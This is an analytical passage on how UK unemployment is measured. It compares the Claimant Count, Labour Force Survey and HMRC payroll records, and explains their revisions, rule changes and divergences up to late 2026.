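*Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to May 2022* put the number of claimants at 1.43 million, and by the time DWP published it, the modelled series and the ordinary count were following the same trend. DWP ended the series with *Alternative Claimant Count statistics January 2013 to August 2022* (2022), explaining that 89 per cent of claimants of unemployment-related benefits had by then moved to UC or contribution-based JSA. The model had corrected for the move to UC, but the series ended before the government changed UC's own rules.

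### The 2024 rise in the earnings threshold

Before 2022, a single UC claimant needed to work only about nine hours a week at the National Living Wage to be excused from looking for more work. The government raised this earnings threshold in steps. DWP's *Universal Credit (Administrative Earnings Threshold) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) made the latest increase, from the equivalent of 15 hours to 18 for an individual and from 24 to 29 for a couple's combined earnings. DWP (2024) put the new thresholds at £892 and £1,437 a month at that year's wage rates. According to Citizens Advice's *Check how the new earnings rules affect your Universal Credit*, the new rules applied from 13 May 2024, but not to carers, parents of children under three or others who did not have to work.

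For example, a shop assistant who worked 16 hours a week at the National Living Wage earned about £793 a month. The old threshold was worth about £743 a month at the same wage, so she was not in the Claimant Count. Under the new threshold she was included, although her job, hours and pay had not changed.

The government expected the change to affect more than 180,000 claimants, and the ONS estimates that it added around 120,000 to the count in the summer of 2024. Workplace Journal's *UK employment rate dips while pay growth remains strong new data reveals* (2024) gives a first estimate of 1.663 million for June, so the rule accounted for up to about 7 per cent of the total. The ONS did not adjust the earlier figures, and it reports that the count has since drifted back towards its previous level. Anyone using the count to track job losses would have mistaken the effects of the rule change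 for a wave of layoffs in 2024 and a recovery afterwards.

### Why the first estimate is too high

The ONS publishes a provisional total each month and revises it the next. The revision is nearly always downwards, usually by about 20,000, because DWP initially puts new UC claimants in the Searching for Work group and later removes some of them. Someone who claims after an illness may stay in the group until a Work Capability Assessment finds that they cannot work. After the first extract, the JSA figures change only through seasonal adjustment.

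An error of 20,000 is only 1.2 per cent of a total of about 1.7 million, but it can be several times the monthly change. Let Lₜ be the revised total for month t, and suppose the first total is too high by b. When the ONS first publishes the change for that month, it has already corrected the total for the month before. The result is:

first estimate of the change = (Lₜ + b) − Lₜ₋₁ = (Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + b

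Every month, the whole error goes into the reported change in claimants. For example, the release of 17 November 2026 showed 33,200 more claimants in October and cut September's increase from 30,300 to 9,800, according to *英国10月失业金申请人数为3.32万人，前值由3.03万人修正为0.98万人* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The newspaper's earlier headlines show similar cuts for March and April. *GB*, an economic calendar from the exchange operator CME Group, shows a larger cut for October 2025.

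| Month | First estimate of the change | Revised a month later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | +29,000 | −3,900 | −32,900 |
| March 2026 | +26,800 | +4,900 | −21,900 |
| April 2026 | +26,500 | +8,300 | −18,200 |
| September 2026 | +30,300 | +9,800 | −20,500 |

The three downward revisions for 2026 average 20,200, in line with the ONS's usual figure. The first estimates for those months add up to 83,600 extra claimants, but the revised figures add up to 23,000. In October 2025 the revision turned a rise into a fall.

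If October 2026's figure is revised like September's, the increase of 33,200 will shrink to about 12,700 in the December release. A revision as large as the one a year earlier would leave almost none of the increase. A simple correction would be to subtract the average revision from each new figure, but the size of the error depends on how many new claimants have health problems or other reasons not to look for work, and that number can change. The ONS and DWP are discussing whether to adjust the first estimate.

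The November release also gave a rate of 4.46 per cent for October. 每日经济新闻's *英国10月失业率为4.46%，前值4.4%* (2026) called it the unemployment rate, but it is almost certainly the Claimant Count rate, since the headline LFS rate covers three months rather than one. The ONS calculates the Claimant Count rate by dividing the number of claimants by the number of jobs plus claimants. With 1.692 million claimants in August and 36.7 million jobs in June, that gives 4.4 per cent. Someone with two jobs is counted twice in the denominator, so the rate is not comparable with the LFS rate even when the two are close.

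The Claimant Count never includes some corrections in the months they apply to. If a claimant wins an appeal and DWP backdates the award by three months, the claim enters the count only in the month of the decision. DWP publishes its own benefit statistics several months later and includes most such cases, which is one reason its figures differ from the ONS's.

### Speed and local detail

The Claimant Count has no sampling error, and it is taken on a single date, whereas the LFS averages three months. On 18 August 2026, Nomis, the ONS's website for local statistics, published the count for 9 July (*July 2026 data released*, 2026). The latest survey estimates then covered April to June, so many redundancies in early July could have shown up in the count but not in the survey. However, the first estimate of a monthly change in the count is usually about 20,000 too high, so a small rise in claims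 would have been hard to tell from the usual error until September.

The Claimant Count's greatest advantage is local detail, which the LFS cannot match because it interviews too few people. Midlands Engine (2024), a regional partnership, used the April 2024 count to compare all 1,511 electoral wards in its area. Claimants made up 3.0 per cent of people aged 16 and over in the UK, and 419 of the wards were at or above that level. The figure was 17.2 per cent in Lozells, in Birmingham, while Ashby Castle, in Leicestershire, had no claimants. The count can also be broken down by age and sex, although the ONS rounds detailed figures to the nearest five.

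These comparisons work because the same benefit rules apply everywhere and change little from month to month, so a ward with many claimants probably has many unemployed people too. They can fail when a new benefit reaches some places before others, as happened in Newcastle, or where many residents cannot claim. Keele, in Staffordshire, has a university and had the second-lowest share of claimants in the Midlands Engine comparison, at 0.1 per cent. Most full-time students cannot claim even if they are looking for work, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people in Keele want a job.

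In a 2018 DWP consultation, users said they relied on the count to plan jobcentre staffing, allocate money between areas and make short-term forecasts at the Bank of England. The London Datastore's *London claimant count* recommends it for tracking local changes quickly, but warns that many new claimants are not wholly unemployed, since some have low-paid jobs or are temporarily not looking for work.

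## Why the two counts differ and when they moved apart

The Claimant Count and LFS unemployment include many of the same people, but they differ because some people are counted in only one. Some jobless people look for work without claiming benefits, and some claimants have a job or are not looking for one. When either group changes in size, the gap between the two totals changes, whether or not anyone has lost a job.

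### One equation for the gap

Everyone of working age falls into one of four boxes:

| | In the Claimant Count | Not in the Claimant Count |
|---|---|---|
| **Unemployed in the LFS** | O: unemployed claimants | A: unemployed people who do not claim, such as students, people with savings or a working partner, and people who choose not to |
| **Employed or inactive in the LFS** | B: claimants who work a few hours a week, or who have not looked for a job in the past month | Everyone else |

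The two totals are therefore:

LFS unemployment = O + A

Claimant Count = O + B

Subtracting one from the other removes the people they share:

Claimant Count − LFS unemployment = B − A

The gap between the two measures can be zero even when they count different people, as with the two people in Leeds who lost their jobs in April 2026. By the autumn the young man has his 12-hour bar job and still claims UC, so he is in the Claimant Count, although the survey classes him as employed. His former team leader is still looking for work and is unemployed in the survey, but she has dropped out of the Claimant Count because her JSA has run out.

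The equation also works for changes. If the count rises by 10,000 while unemployment falls by 20,000, then B has grown by 30,000 more than A.

### What the published figures show

The LFS estimated unemployment at 1,778,000 in May to July 2026. The ONS put the Claimant Count for August at 1.692 million, and 每日经济新闻 reported a monthly rise of 27,800, so the July count was about 1.664 million. Unemployed people who did not claim therefore outnumbered claimants who were working or inactive by about 114,000. The survey's margin of error is 95,000, so the true difference could be between about 20,000 and 210,000.

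These totals do not show how many people are in both. The overlaps in this table are illustrative, and all three fit the published totals equally well:

| Illustrative overlap (O) | Unemployed, not claiming (A) | Claiming, not unemployed (B) | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 978,000 | 864,000 | −114,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 778,000 | 664,000 | −114,000 |
| 1,200,000 | 578,000 | 464,000 | −114,000 |

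Other figures narrow the range a little. According to DWP's *Get Britain Working labour market insights July 2026* (2026), 56.6 per cent of the Searching for Work group in March 2026 had gone at least six months without earnings. At most 43.4 per cent can therefore have been in paid work that month, or about 720,000 people if the same share applied to the whole count. The real number must be lower, because the 43.4 per cent also includes people who had lost a job in the previous six months. This figure does not show how many claimants were inactive.

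The best evidence on unemployed people who do not claim concerns the young. Wilson (2020), in *What's going on with the unemployment data?*, an article for the Institute for Employment Studies, reported that under Universal Credit (UC) there had been on average 450,000 more unemployed young people in the survey than in the claimant count. Because the count can also include young people whom the survey does not class as unemployed, an average of at least 450,000 unemployed young people were not claiming.

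In a written answer published on Parallel Parliament (2026), DWP said it had not commissioned any independent analysis of how many newly unemployed people claim benefits. Measuring the overlap between the two counts directly would require linking people's survey answers to their benefit records.

### How the ONS makes the two series comparable

The ONS publishes a monthly dataset that removes some of the known differences. It makes three adjustments.

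- **Age.** The LFS counts unemployed people aged 16 and over, while the headline Claimant Count starts at 18 and includes few people over State Pension age. The dataset limits unemployment to ages 18 to 64.
- **Full-time students.** Most cannot claim, so the dataset leaves out unemployed students aged 18 to 24.
- **Timing.** The dataset averages three months of the count to match the survey's three months of interviews, so the July to September figure uses the counts of 9 July, 13 August and 10 September 2026.

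The adjustments for age and students remove people only from the survey total, so they always raise the claimant count relative to unemployment. Suppose a town has 1,800 unemployed people and 1,650 claimants. The count is 150 lower than unemployment. If 400 of the unemployed are under 18, over 64 or young full-time students, adjusted unemployment is 1,400 and the count is 250 higher. The count can be lower than the headline unemployment total but higher than the adjusted total the ONS uses for comparison.

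After the adjustments, the survey total still includes an unemployed student aged 30, or an unemployed person whose partner earns too much for them to claim. The claimant count still includes claimants who are working or inactive.

### 1997 to 2015: the survey figure is higher

In its April quality article, ONS (2026) describes adjusted LFS unemployment as consistently higher than the Claimant Count from early 1997 to mid-2015. For example, the gap in the unadjusted Scottish figures for the turn of 1999 was about 47,000, more than twice the survey's margin of error.

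Most of this gap came from definitions. The survey included people looking for work who could not get JSA or did not want it. *Measuring unemployment* (Whittaker, 2012), an analysis for the Resolution Foundation think tank, showed that the gap also varied with the economy. Between 1971 and the mid-2000s, the claimant count usually rose faster than unemployment in a downturn and fell faster in a recovery. Recessions put people with steady work records out of a job, and these people tend to qualify for benefits. Those still unemployed in good times are more likely to have been out of work for a long time or to have little work history.

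Whittaker dated the widening of the gap from the mid-1990s and thought tighter benefit conditions had probably added to it. After the six-month limit on contribution-based JSA took effect in October 1996, people without a low household income left the count sooner, even if they were still looking for work.

Unlike earlier recessions, the recession of 2008 and 2009 did not narrow the gap. The two measures rose together, and in 2010 the claimant count fell while unemployment stayed flat. Whittaker suggested that many people had reached the six-month limit on contribution-based JSA, and that the recession had hit young people hardest. Recent graduates had often paid too little National Insurance to qualify for the benefit, and some may not have wanted to claim before starting their first job.

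Whittaker also saw a possible sign of convergence in the figures for June to August 2012, when unemployment fell by 50,000 to 2.53 million and the number of JSA claimants fell by 12,000. This was weak evidence, because the two falls differed by only 38,000. The survey's margin of error on a quarterly change is about 100,000 now, and it would still have been well above 38,000 with the larger sample of 2012.

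Survey error cannot explain a gap that kept the same sign for 18 years. The response rate was also much higher then. According to *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, an article by the Labour MP Curtis (2026), more than eight in ten selected households took part in the early 1990s, compared with just under six in ten in 2019.

### 2015 to 2020: the two measures converge and cross

During the roll-out of UC, the claimant count rose while LFS unemployment fell. The ONS has given two dates for the end of the long period when LFS unemployment was higher than the count. Its April 2026 article says mid-2015, while an older ONS guide to labour market sources says mid-2019. The most likely explanation is that the gap began to close in 2015 and the count overtook LFS unemployment in 2019, since the older guide also describes the two measures moving closer together during the roll-out.

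By March 2020 the headline totals for the claimant count and LFS unemployment were almost equal. Wilson reported that the claimant count rose by 125 per cent in two months to 2.8 million in May, so it must have been about 1.24 million in March. LFS unemployment was close to 1.3 million. On the ONS's adjusted comparison, which leaves out students and the youngest and oldest jobseekers, the claimant count was already higher than LFS unemployment.

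Benefit rules were the main cause, because Universal Credit (UC) brought two groups into the claimant count. Some people were already looking for work and counted as unemployed in the survey, so they now appeared in both measures. Others had a low-paid job or were not looking for work, so they appeared only in the claimant count. Each person added from either group changes the gap by the same amount, but the first group makes the claimant count a better measure of unemployment and the second makes it worse.

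As the roll-out progressed, the ordinary count moved closer to DWP's Alternative Claimant Count, which removed the effect of the roll-out. This supports the explanation, because a real rise in joblessness would have raised both series. Errors in the survey, whose response rate was falling, may also have narrowed the gap between the survey and the count, but they could not have made the count rise.

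### The gap by age

The roll-out affected age groups differently, and the ONS (April 2026) compares the two measures for each:

| Age | Before UC | 2015 to 2020 | Since the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | Count lower | Count still lower | Count lower |
| 25 to 49 | Count lower | Count rises above unemployment | Count higher |
| 50 and over | Count lower | Count rises to about the same level | About the same |

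The claimant count for people aged 18 to 24 exceeded survey unemployment only during the pandemic. Young people are the most likely to be full-time students, who generally cannot claim, or to have too short a work history for contribution-based JSA. Those who live with their parents may also feel less need to claim.

People aged 25 to 49 are more likely to have children or a partner on a low income, and so to belong to a household that claims UC. UC requires many of them to look for more work even if they work part-time, which probably explains why the claimant count is higher than survey unemployment at these ages.

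The two counts can give similar totals for people aged 50 and over while including different people. Many older jobseekers can't claim because of their savings or a partner's earnings, while other older people claim but are too ill to look for work and are waiting for DWP to assess them. These two groups may be about the same size, which would keep the totals similar.

The nearly equal national totals in 2026 therefore hide gaps in opposite directions. These gaps also make the claimant count a particularly poor guide to joblessness among the young. About a million young people are not in education, employment or training, and Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, said in Vigar's briefing that three in four get little support because help goes to people on unemployment-related benefits. Many of those young people are inactive, so LFS unemployment excludes them too.

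### 2020: claims more than double

The widest gap opened in spring 2020. Between 12 March and 14 May, the Claimant Count rose from about 1.24 million to 2.8 million. The latest survey estimate of unemployment was still close to 1.3 million, and the unemployment rate was the lowest since 1974.

Part of the explanation was timing. The survey estimate covered February to April, and two of those three months came before the crisis. Wilson therefore compared single months, and worked out where the rise of 1.0 million claimants between March and April might have come from:

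| Change from March to April 2020 | Approximate number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More unemployed people | 40,000 | LFS, within the margin of error |
| More people out of work but not looking | 290,000 | LFS |
| More claimants with low earnings | 190,000 | UC records |
| Remainder | 480,000 | Subtraction |
| **Rise in the Claimant Count** | **1,000,000** | Benefit records |

The second row is based on the assumption that everyone who stopped working and did not look for another job claimed benefits, which is unlikely to be exactly right. Most of these people seem to have been self-employed. The third row covers people who had some pay but less than the earnings threshold, which was then £338 a month for a single person and £541 for a couple.

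Wilson suggested that most of the remainder were people who said in the survey that they were away from a job, although nobody was paying them. The LFS counts such people as employed. They might have been waiting to start a job that their employer had postponed, or have worked irregular hours for a firm that had not put them on furlough, the government scheme that paid wages during the lockdown. Payroll records fitted this explanation, showing 450,000 fewer paid employees in April than in March.

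Later figures support Wilson's suggestion. The ONS estimated that more than 470,000 people were away from work without pay because of the pandemic in April to June 2020, and that 215,000 still were in July to September. It thought many had claimed benefits. These figures do not prove the suggestion, because the survey estimate does not identify which of these people were claimants.

The gap narrowed as people started looking for work again. An inactive claimant who begins a job search moves from B to O, which raises LFS unemployment and leaves the Claimant Count unchanged. LFS unemployment reached 1.62 million in July to September 2020, 318,000 more than a year earlier. Over the summer, the combined number of inactive people who might start looking for work and people away from a job without pay fell from 2.18 million to 1.72 million.

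Definitions account for most of the 2020 gap. Someone who had lost all their income could be a claimant whether the survey classified them as employed, unemployed or inactive. Changes to benefit rules also mattered. DWP suspended the requirement to look for work, so the count included people who did not have to search, and it relaxed the benefit rules for self-employed people. Workers on furlough could also claim UC to top up their wages. There were problems with the survey during the pandemic, but they could explain the whole gap only if the survey had missed about a million newly unemployed people in a month.

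Neither measure was a reliable guide to job losses that spring. Wilson estimated that at least a million fewer people were working without support from the furlough scheme, close to the rise in claims. But the claimant count included people who still had jobs, and the unemployment rate left out nearly everyone who had lost work and was waiting for the lockdown to end.

### 2024 to early 2026: unemployment rises and claims fall

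The two measures then moved in opposite directions. Movement to Work's *The Claimant Count* (2024), a charity's summary of the figures published in September 2024, gives 1,792,000 claimants and 1.44 million unemployed people, so the claimant count was about 350,000 higher. In November 2025 there were 1.683 million claimants, according to the ONS, about 200,000 fewer than the 1.88 million people unemployed in October to December.

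Part of this swing comes from the survey's reweighting in December 2024. On the newer weights, unemployment in mid-2024 was about 1.48 million, which reduces the swing from about 550,000 to 510,000.

The 2024 rise in the earnings threshold explains some of the rest. That change had added around 120,000 people to the claimant count, and the count's whole fall of 109,000 between the two dates could be that effect wearing off. That leaves about 400,000 more unemployed people with no matching rise in claims.

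The difference was smaller over a single year. The count fell by 30,000 in the year to January 2026, according to DWP's written answer. The ONS reported that the unemployment rate rose by 0.5 percentage points in the year to January to March 2026, or about 180,000 people. Even if the threshold's entire effect had faded within that year, the count would have risen by only 90,000 without it, half as much as unemployment. The remaining gap of 90,000 is within the survey's margin of error for a yearly change, 132,000. Together, sampling error and the rule change could therefore explain the divergence over one year, but not all of it since mid-2024.

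Definitions may explain part of the remainder. Employment and unemployment both grew over this period because people moved out of inactivity. Someone who starts looking for work after years at home often has no recent National Insurance contributions, and may have a partner whose earnings rule out UC. A UC claimant who is excused from work because of illness but starts looking for a job becomes unemployed in the LFS without joining the count. Both cases would add to A.

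Survey error may also explain part of the divergence. The comparison starts in mid-2024, when the survey's estimates were still volatile. If the survey found too few unemployed people then, the measured rise since then is too large. As the survey recovered, it may also have included more people who were working or looking for work, making the movement out of inactivity look bigger than it was. The published data are not enough to separate these effects, and in April 2026 the ONS and DWP were still discussing the reasons for the divergence.

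### The readings of November 2026

The ONS survey put unemployment at 4.9 per cent for May to July, 4.7 per cent for June to August (Financial News, *UK unemployment edges down to 4.7% as pay growth holds at 3.7%*, 2026) and 4.6 per cent for July to September, the last figure published on 17 November 2026. The Claimant Count rose by 33,200 in October, according to the first estimate. Curtis wrote that unemployment seemed to be going up and down at the same time, and pointed out that payrolls had fallen by 32,000 over the same three months as the survey.

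Revisions and timing explain most of the apparent conflict between the claims and survey figures. After the usual downward revision, the October rise in claims would be nearer 13,000, or less than 1 per cent of the total. The October count was also taken on 8 October, so it cannot contradict a survey figure for July to September.

The claimant rate has also hardly changed over a longer period, from the spring to October. 每日经济新闻 reported first estimates of 4.42 per cent for April and 4.46 per cent for both May and October. In each case, the revised rate for the month before was 4.4 per cent.

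Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall in unemployment. The rate has dropped 0.6 points from 5.2 per cent in October to December 2025, which is more than the survey's margin of error on a yearly change, a little under 0.4 points. The small steps from 4.9 to 4.7 and 4.6 per cent are weak evidence of a fall because the latest three estimates overlap.

The survey improvements that brought in more employed people might explain some of the divergence. Their effect on the unemployment rate depends on whom those extra workers replace in the weighted totals. If they replace inactive people, the rate hardly changes, because the number of unemployed people stays the same and the active population grows only slightly. If they replace unemployed people, the effect is much larger. Moving 100,000 people from unemployed to employed would lower the rate by nearly 0.3 percentage points.

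The interviewer shortage of May 2026 may also have exaggerated the fall in the survey rate since the summer. In one test, ONS (2026) put the shortage's effect on the March to May rate at about 0.1 points. The affected interviews ran from early May to mid-June, so they were in the May to July estimate, partly in the June to August one, and not in the July to September one. If they raised the rate, it would have fallen as they dropped out.

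EconoTimes reported that employment rose by 155,000. This must be the change over the quarter, because the rise over the year was 427,000. The survey's margin of error on a quarterly change in employment is about 178,000, so this rise is also too small to be certain of.

The two totals are now close again. A claimant rate of 4.46 per cent implies about 1.71 million claimants in October, and an unemployment rate of 4.6 per cent implies about 1.67 million unemployed people over the summer. But the measures still disagree within age groups, and the gap for people aged 18 to 24 is in the opposite direction to the gap for those aged 25 to 49.

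These figures suggest that unemployment was probably lower in the summer of 2026 than at the end of 2025, though by an uncertain amount, and that the number of claimants had barely changed. They cannot rule out job losses among people who neither look for work nor claim benefits, because neither count includes them.

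## Payroll records as a check on the survey

Employers report to HMRC what they pay each employee, and HMRC and the ONS use these reports to produce a monthly count of payrolled employees that goes back to July 2014. The count covers everyone on a payroll, so it has no sampling error, and nobody can decline to take part. That makes it the best available check on the LFS estimate of the number of employees. It cannot check the unemployment rate directly, because people without a payroll job do not appear in it.

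### From payslips to a monthly total

As the ONS's *Earnings and employment from Pay As You Earn Real Time Information, UK* (2026) explains, the figure for a month is the average number of people who had at least one payroll job on each day of that month:

payrolled employees = (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_D) / D

Here N₁ is the number of people with a payroll job on the first day of the month, and D is the number of days in that month. Some employers pay weekly and others monthly, so statisticians first convert pay periods into calendar months, a step called calendarisation.

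The 22-year-old in Leeds who lost his job on 20 April 2026 was on a payroll for 20 of April's 30 days, so he counts as two thirds of an employee in the April total and zero in May's. If a firm dismissed 3,000 people on the same day, the April total would fall by 1,000 and the May total by another 2,000. When the 22-year-old starts his 12-hour bar job, he counts as one payrolled employee again, just as he did when he worked full-time.

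Someone with two payroll jobs counts once in the payroll count of employees but twice in HMRC's count of jobs, *UK payrolled employments by nationality region industry age and sex*. If they lose one job, the number of employments falls but the number of employees does not change.

### The early estimate and its revisions

The ONS publishes the payroll count about as quickly as the Claimant Count. The figure for July 2026 came out on 18 August. Because they are produced so quickly, early estimates use on average only about 85 per cent of the information, and statisticians impute the rest. A month later they have between 98 and 99 per cent and revise the figure.

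If the missing 15 per cent of information covers 15 per cent of employees, it concerns about 4.5 million people. An error of only 1 per cent in the imputed part would then move the total by 45,000, which is more than the usual monthly change. The revisions over the past year show how much this matters:

| Month | First estimate of the monthly change | Estimate a month later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | −0.1% | 0.0% |
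| April 2026 | −100,000 | −53,000 |
| June 2026 | −4,000 | −13,000 |

In May the ONS estimated that payrolls had lost 100,000 employees in April, and in June it cut that estimate by nearly half. It also cut its estimate of the fall over the year from 210,000 to 138,000. The ONS warns that early estimates for the first months of the tax year, which begins in April, can be less certain than others.

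First estimates of the Claimant Count are nearly always too high, so readers can roughly allow for the error. The payroll revisions in the table go in both directions, so they are harder to predict. EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026) gives a provisional fall of 34,000 employees for October 2026. A revision like April's would turn that fall into a small rise.

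### Who is an employee

The survey and the payroll count use different tests. The LFS asks people about their work in a particular week, and they describe for themselves whether they are employees or self-employed in their main job. The payroll count depends on whether an employer reported paying them. Most workers pass both tests or neither, but some do not:

| Person | In the LFS | In the payroll count |
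|---|---|---|
| Plumber who works for himself | Self-employed | Not counted |
| The same plumber with a Saturday job in a shop | Self-employed, with a second job | Counted |
| Consultant paid through the payroll of her own company | Whichever she says | Counted |
| Waiter paid in cash that his employer does not report | Employee | Not counted |
| Jobless person looking for work | Unemployed | Not counted |

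The two totals therefore differ even when both are accurate, as the ONS tells users to expect. A change in how people work can also move one total but not the other. If a contractor who used to invoice a client joins its payroll, the number of payrolled employees rises by one, but the number of people in work stays the same.

Payroll records also cannot show what people are doing when they are not on a payroll. Someone who leaves a payroll may have become self-employed, retired, emigrated, gone to university or started looking for another job. The ONS (2023) made this point in a blog post defending the LFS, saying that payrolls and its survey of employers had shown similar trends in employee numbers since the pandemic, but that neither could show why other people were not working.

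HMRC breaks its payroll figures down by nationality, region, industry, age and sex, but not by occupation, which is the most serious omission for measuring job loss from AI. Industry is a poor substitute because it describes the employer's business, not the employee's work. A bank's customer service staff are counted under finance and insurance, while a call-centre contractor's are counted under administrative and support services, along with cleaners and agency temps. That sector gained 63,000 employees in the year to July 2026, more than any other, so call centres could have cut thousands of jobs without the sector's total falling.

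The payroll count has far more local detail than the survey. In the same year the number of employees fell by 1.8 per cent in Camden and the City of London and rose by 1.5 per cent in Mid Ulster. These figures are based on where employees live, so job losses from the closure of a City office would be spread across the commuter belt.

### Payroll jobs by age

In the year to July 2026, the number of payrolled employees fell by 94,000. Employees aged 65 and over increased by 68,000, so the number under 65 must have fallen by about 162,000. People under 25 accounted for only 7,000 of that fall.

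Counts of payrolled employees can mislead when an age group is growing or shrinking. In July 2026 the ONS published payrolled employees as a percentage of the population for the first time, using its population estimates up to 2024 and projections after that. The rate for people under 65 was 66.3 per cent in June 2026, below its level before the pandemic and the lowest since August 2021. It had generally been falling since March 2023. It is well below the LFS employment rate of about 75 per cent, mainly because it leaves out the self-employed.

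The choice of measure changes which age group seems to be doing worst. People aged 25 to 34 had the largest annual fall in the number of employees, but people under 25 had the largest fall in the rate, which is the share of the age group on payrolls. If a town has 1,000 young people with 500 on payrolls, and a year later has 1,030 young people with 500 on payrolls, the rate drops from 50 to 48.5 per cent even though the number on payrolls has not changed.

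The rate is the better guide to whether young people are finding work, but its fall looks larger than it is if the projected population is too high. The payroll data also do not distinguish whether young people missing from payrolls are unemployed, studying or self-employed. The falling rate is consistent with firms hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but also with higher employment costs or longer education.

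### October 2026: the survey and payrolls disagree

On 20 October 2026 the ONS published conflicting estimates of the annual change in the number of employees. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026) reports that the LFS estimated 29.9 million employees in June to August, 314,000 more than a year earlier, while payroll records showed a fall of 92,000. The ONS's monthly payroll releases support the payroll figure. They put the annual fall at 71,000 for June, 94,000 for July and, in the 20 October release, 111,000 for August, an average of 92,000.

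The survey and payroll changes differ by 406,000. The survey's margin of error on a yearly change in total employment was 286,000 in the summer, and the margin for employees should be about the same, so the survey's increase is only just distinguishable from no change. But sampling error would have to be unusually large to produce the whole difference, and revisions to the payroll figures are too small to close the gap.

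The ONS regards the payroll count as its most reliable measure of employee numbers. It thinks the survey's recovery has brought in more employed people and so temporarily inflated measured growth. Analysts at the Learning and Work Institute also concluded that non-response had distorted the picture of the labour market, but noted that both sources show the market as broadly flat. To test this explanation, the ONS needed to know whether people who answered the survey were more likely to be on a payroll than everyone else.

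### Linking survey answers to payroll records

The ONS had earlier made a similar check using benefit and income records for England and Wales. It calculated that the LFS overestimated employment by 93,000, whereas a comparison with the census had found an underestimate of 110,000. The ONS could not reconcile the two results and concluded that it needed payroll and self-assessment tax data to investigate further.

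On 28 September 2026 the ONS published *Investigating non-response to the Labour Force Survey using administrative data*. Statisticians linked LFS respondents to their PAYE records for every quarter from the start of 2019 to the end of 2025. They then extended the usual survey weights, which already adjust for age, sex and area, so that the sample also matched payroll totals. The study covers only Great Britain because the ONS cannot yet fully link respondents in Northern Ireland.

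In a simplified example, a town has 1,000 adults, and HMRC's records show that 600 of them are on a payroll. A survey interviews 200 of the adults, and linking them to the records shows that 110, or 55 per cent, are on a payroll. With equal weights, each respondent represents five people. To match the records, each of the 110 must represent 5.45 people (600 / 110) and each of the other 90 must represent 4.44 (400 / 90).

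| | Respondents | Estimate with equal weights | Estimate after matching payrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a payroll | 110 | 550 | 600 |
| Self-employed only | 18 | 90 | 80 |
| Unemployed | 9 | 45 | 40 |
| Inactive | 63 | 315 | 280 |
| **All adults** | **200** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The employment rate rises from 64 to 68 per cent. Most of the 50 extra people on payrolls come out of the inactive group, because most people not on a payroll are inactive. The number of unemployed people falls by only five.

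Linking survey responses to payroll records is better than scaling the survey's employees up to the payroll total, because it uses each respondent's payroll record instead of their own description of their work. A plumber who calls himself self-employed but has a Saturday job on a payroll counts towards the payroll total. With linking, such differences in definition are not mistaken for missing respondents.

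### What the linked data showed

The ONS found that the survey included too few people on payrolls in 2019 and too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, at the height of the pandemic. After that it included too few again.

McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, reported that reweighting the survey to match the payroll totals lowers the employment rate during the pandemic and raises it between 2022 and 2024. In early 2024, soon after the sample had shrunk to about 14,000 households, the reweighted employment rate was 0.8 percentage points higher than the published one, a difference of roughly a third of a million people. During 2025 the new weights make no substantial difference.

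A bias of 0.8 points could arise even if workers were only slightly more reluctant than other people to answer. When about 85 per cent of households do not respond, as at the low point for responses in 2023, it takes a difference of less than one point between the employment rates of people who answer and people who do not.

According to the results, employment recovered more strongly after the pandemic than the published survey showed, and inactivity rose less. The results also mean that part of the growth in survey employment between early 2024 and 2025 was only missing workers returning to the sample. Anyone using the survey to look for early job losses from AI in that period could therefore have missed a real decline.

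The study explains less about the gap in October 2026. Its data end in December 2025, and it found little bias during 2025. Over the year starting in 2025, the survey's count of employees rose by 314,000 while the payroll count fell by 92,000. If non-response caused that gap, the survey must have begun to include too many employees in 2026, as it did during the pandemic. The ONS's remarks about who is now responding are consistent with this, but confirming it would take another year of linked data.

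The unemployment rate changes much less than the employment rate. In the town above, the employment rate rises by four points and the unemployment rate falls by one, from 6.6 to 5.6 per cent. If the employment rate rose by only 0.8 points, the unemployment rate would fall by about 0.2 points, which is within the survey's usual margin of error.

The published unemployment rate could still be wrong. The method corrects the balance between people on payrolls and everyone else, but it assumes that the people off payrolls who answer the survey are typical of those who do not. If unemployed people answer more readily than inactive or self-employed people of the same age and area, the unemployment rate will be too high both before and after the adjustment. Payroll records cannot show this because they include none of the three groups. Benefit records and self-assessment tax returns could help detect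 it.

The ONS calls the study a "proof of concept" and advises people to keep using the published rates. McKeown and Ayoubkhani add that the study does not establish the true level of employment, unemployment or inactivity.

### The Resolution Foundation's larger estimate

Two years earlier, the Resolution Foundation had estimated that the LFS was missing far more workers. In *Measuring up*, published that August, Corlett and Slaughter (2024) reported that the survey showed over a million fewer workers than trends in other sources implied. They attributed the gap to low response and the way the ONS weighted the survey to the population.

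The Resolution Foundation's *Get Britain's Stats Working* (November 2024) suggested that the true unemployment rate might be lower than the survey's 4.3 per cent, but probably not by much, so most of the missing workers must have been among those the survey counted as inactive. Inactivity might even have been no higher than in 2019, with fewer people at home looking after children offsetting the rise in long-term sickness. The ONS study agrees on the direction of the error and which rates it affects.

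The Foundation compared how much each source's total had grown since 2019, so its gap included any change in the kinds of work that only one source counts. McKeown and Ayoubkhani linked individual records instead, which they say removes these genuine differences and explains why their estimate of the bias is smaller.

The other reason is that in August 2024 the survey still used older population totals, which the ONS replaced that December. Raising the working-age population from 41 to 42 million at an employment rate of 75 per cent adds 750,000 workers without changing the rate. The Foundation's estimate of one million included workers missing for this reason. The ONS calculated its 0.8-point estimate of the bias in the rate after it had updated the population totals.

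The Foundation used the survey's 2019 level as its starting point, but the linked data indicate that the survey already under-represented employees then. Starting from a higher 2019 figure would have made the Foundation's estimate larger, so the other differences between the two estimates must be big enough to outweigh this. The ONS estimate is the stronger evidence on non-response because it uses the payroll status of the people who answered, whereas the Foundation had to infer the error from the divergence between two data series.

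### The Linked Employer-Employee Dataset

The ONS is also building a Linked Employer-Employee Dataset (LEED), which joins records about workers to records about their employers. McKeown and Ayoubkhani said in September 2026 that the first experimental outputs, on hiring, departures and movements among payrolled employees, were due by the end of the year.

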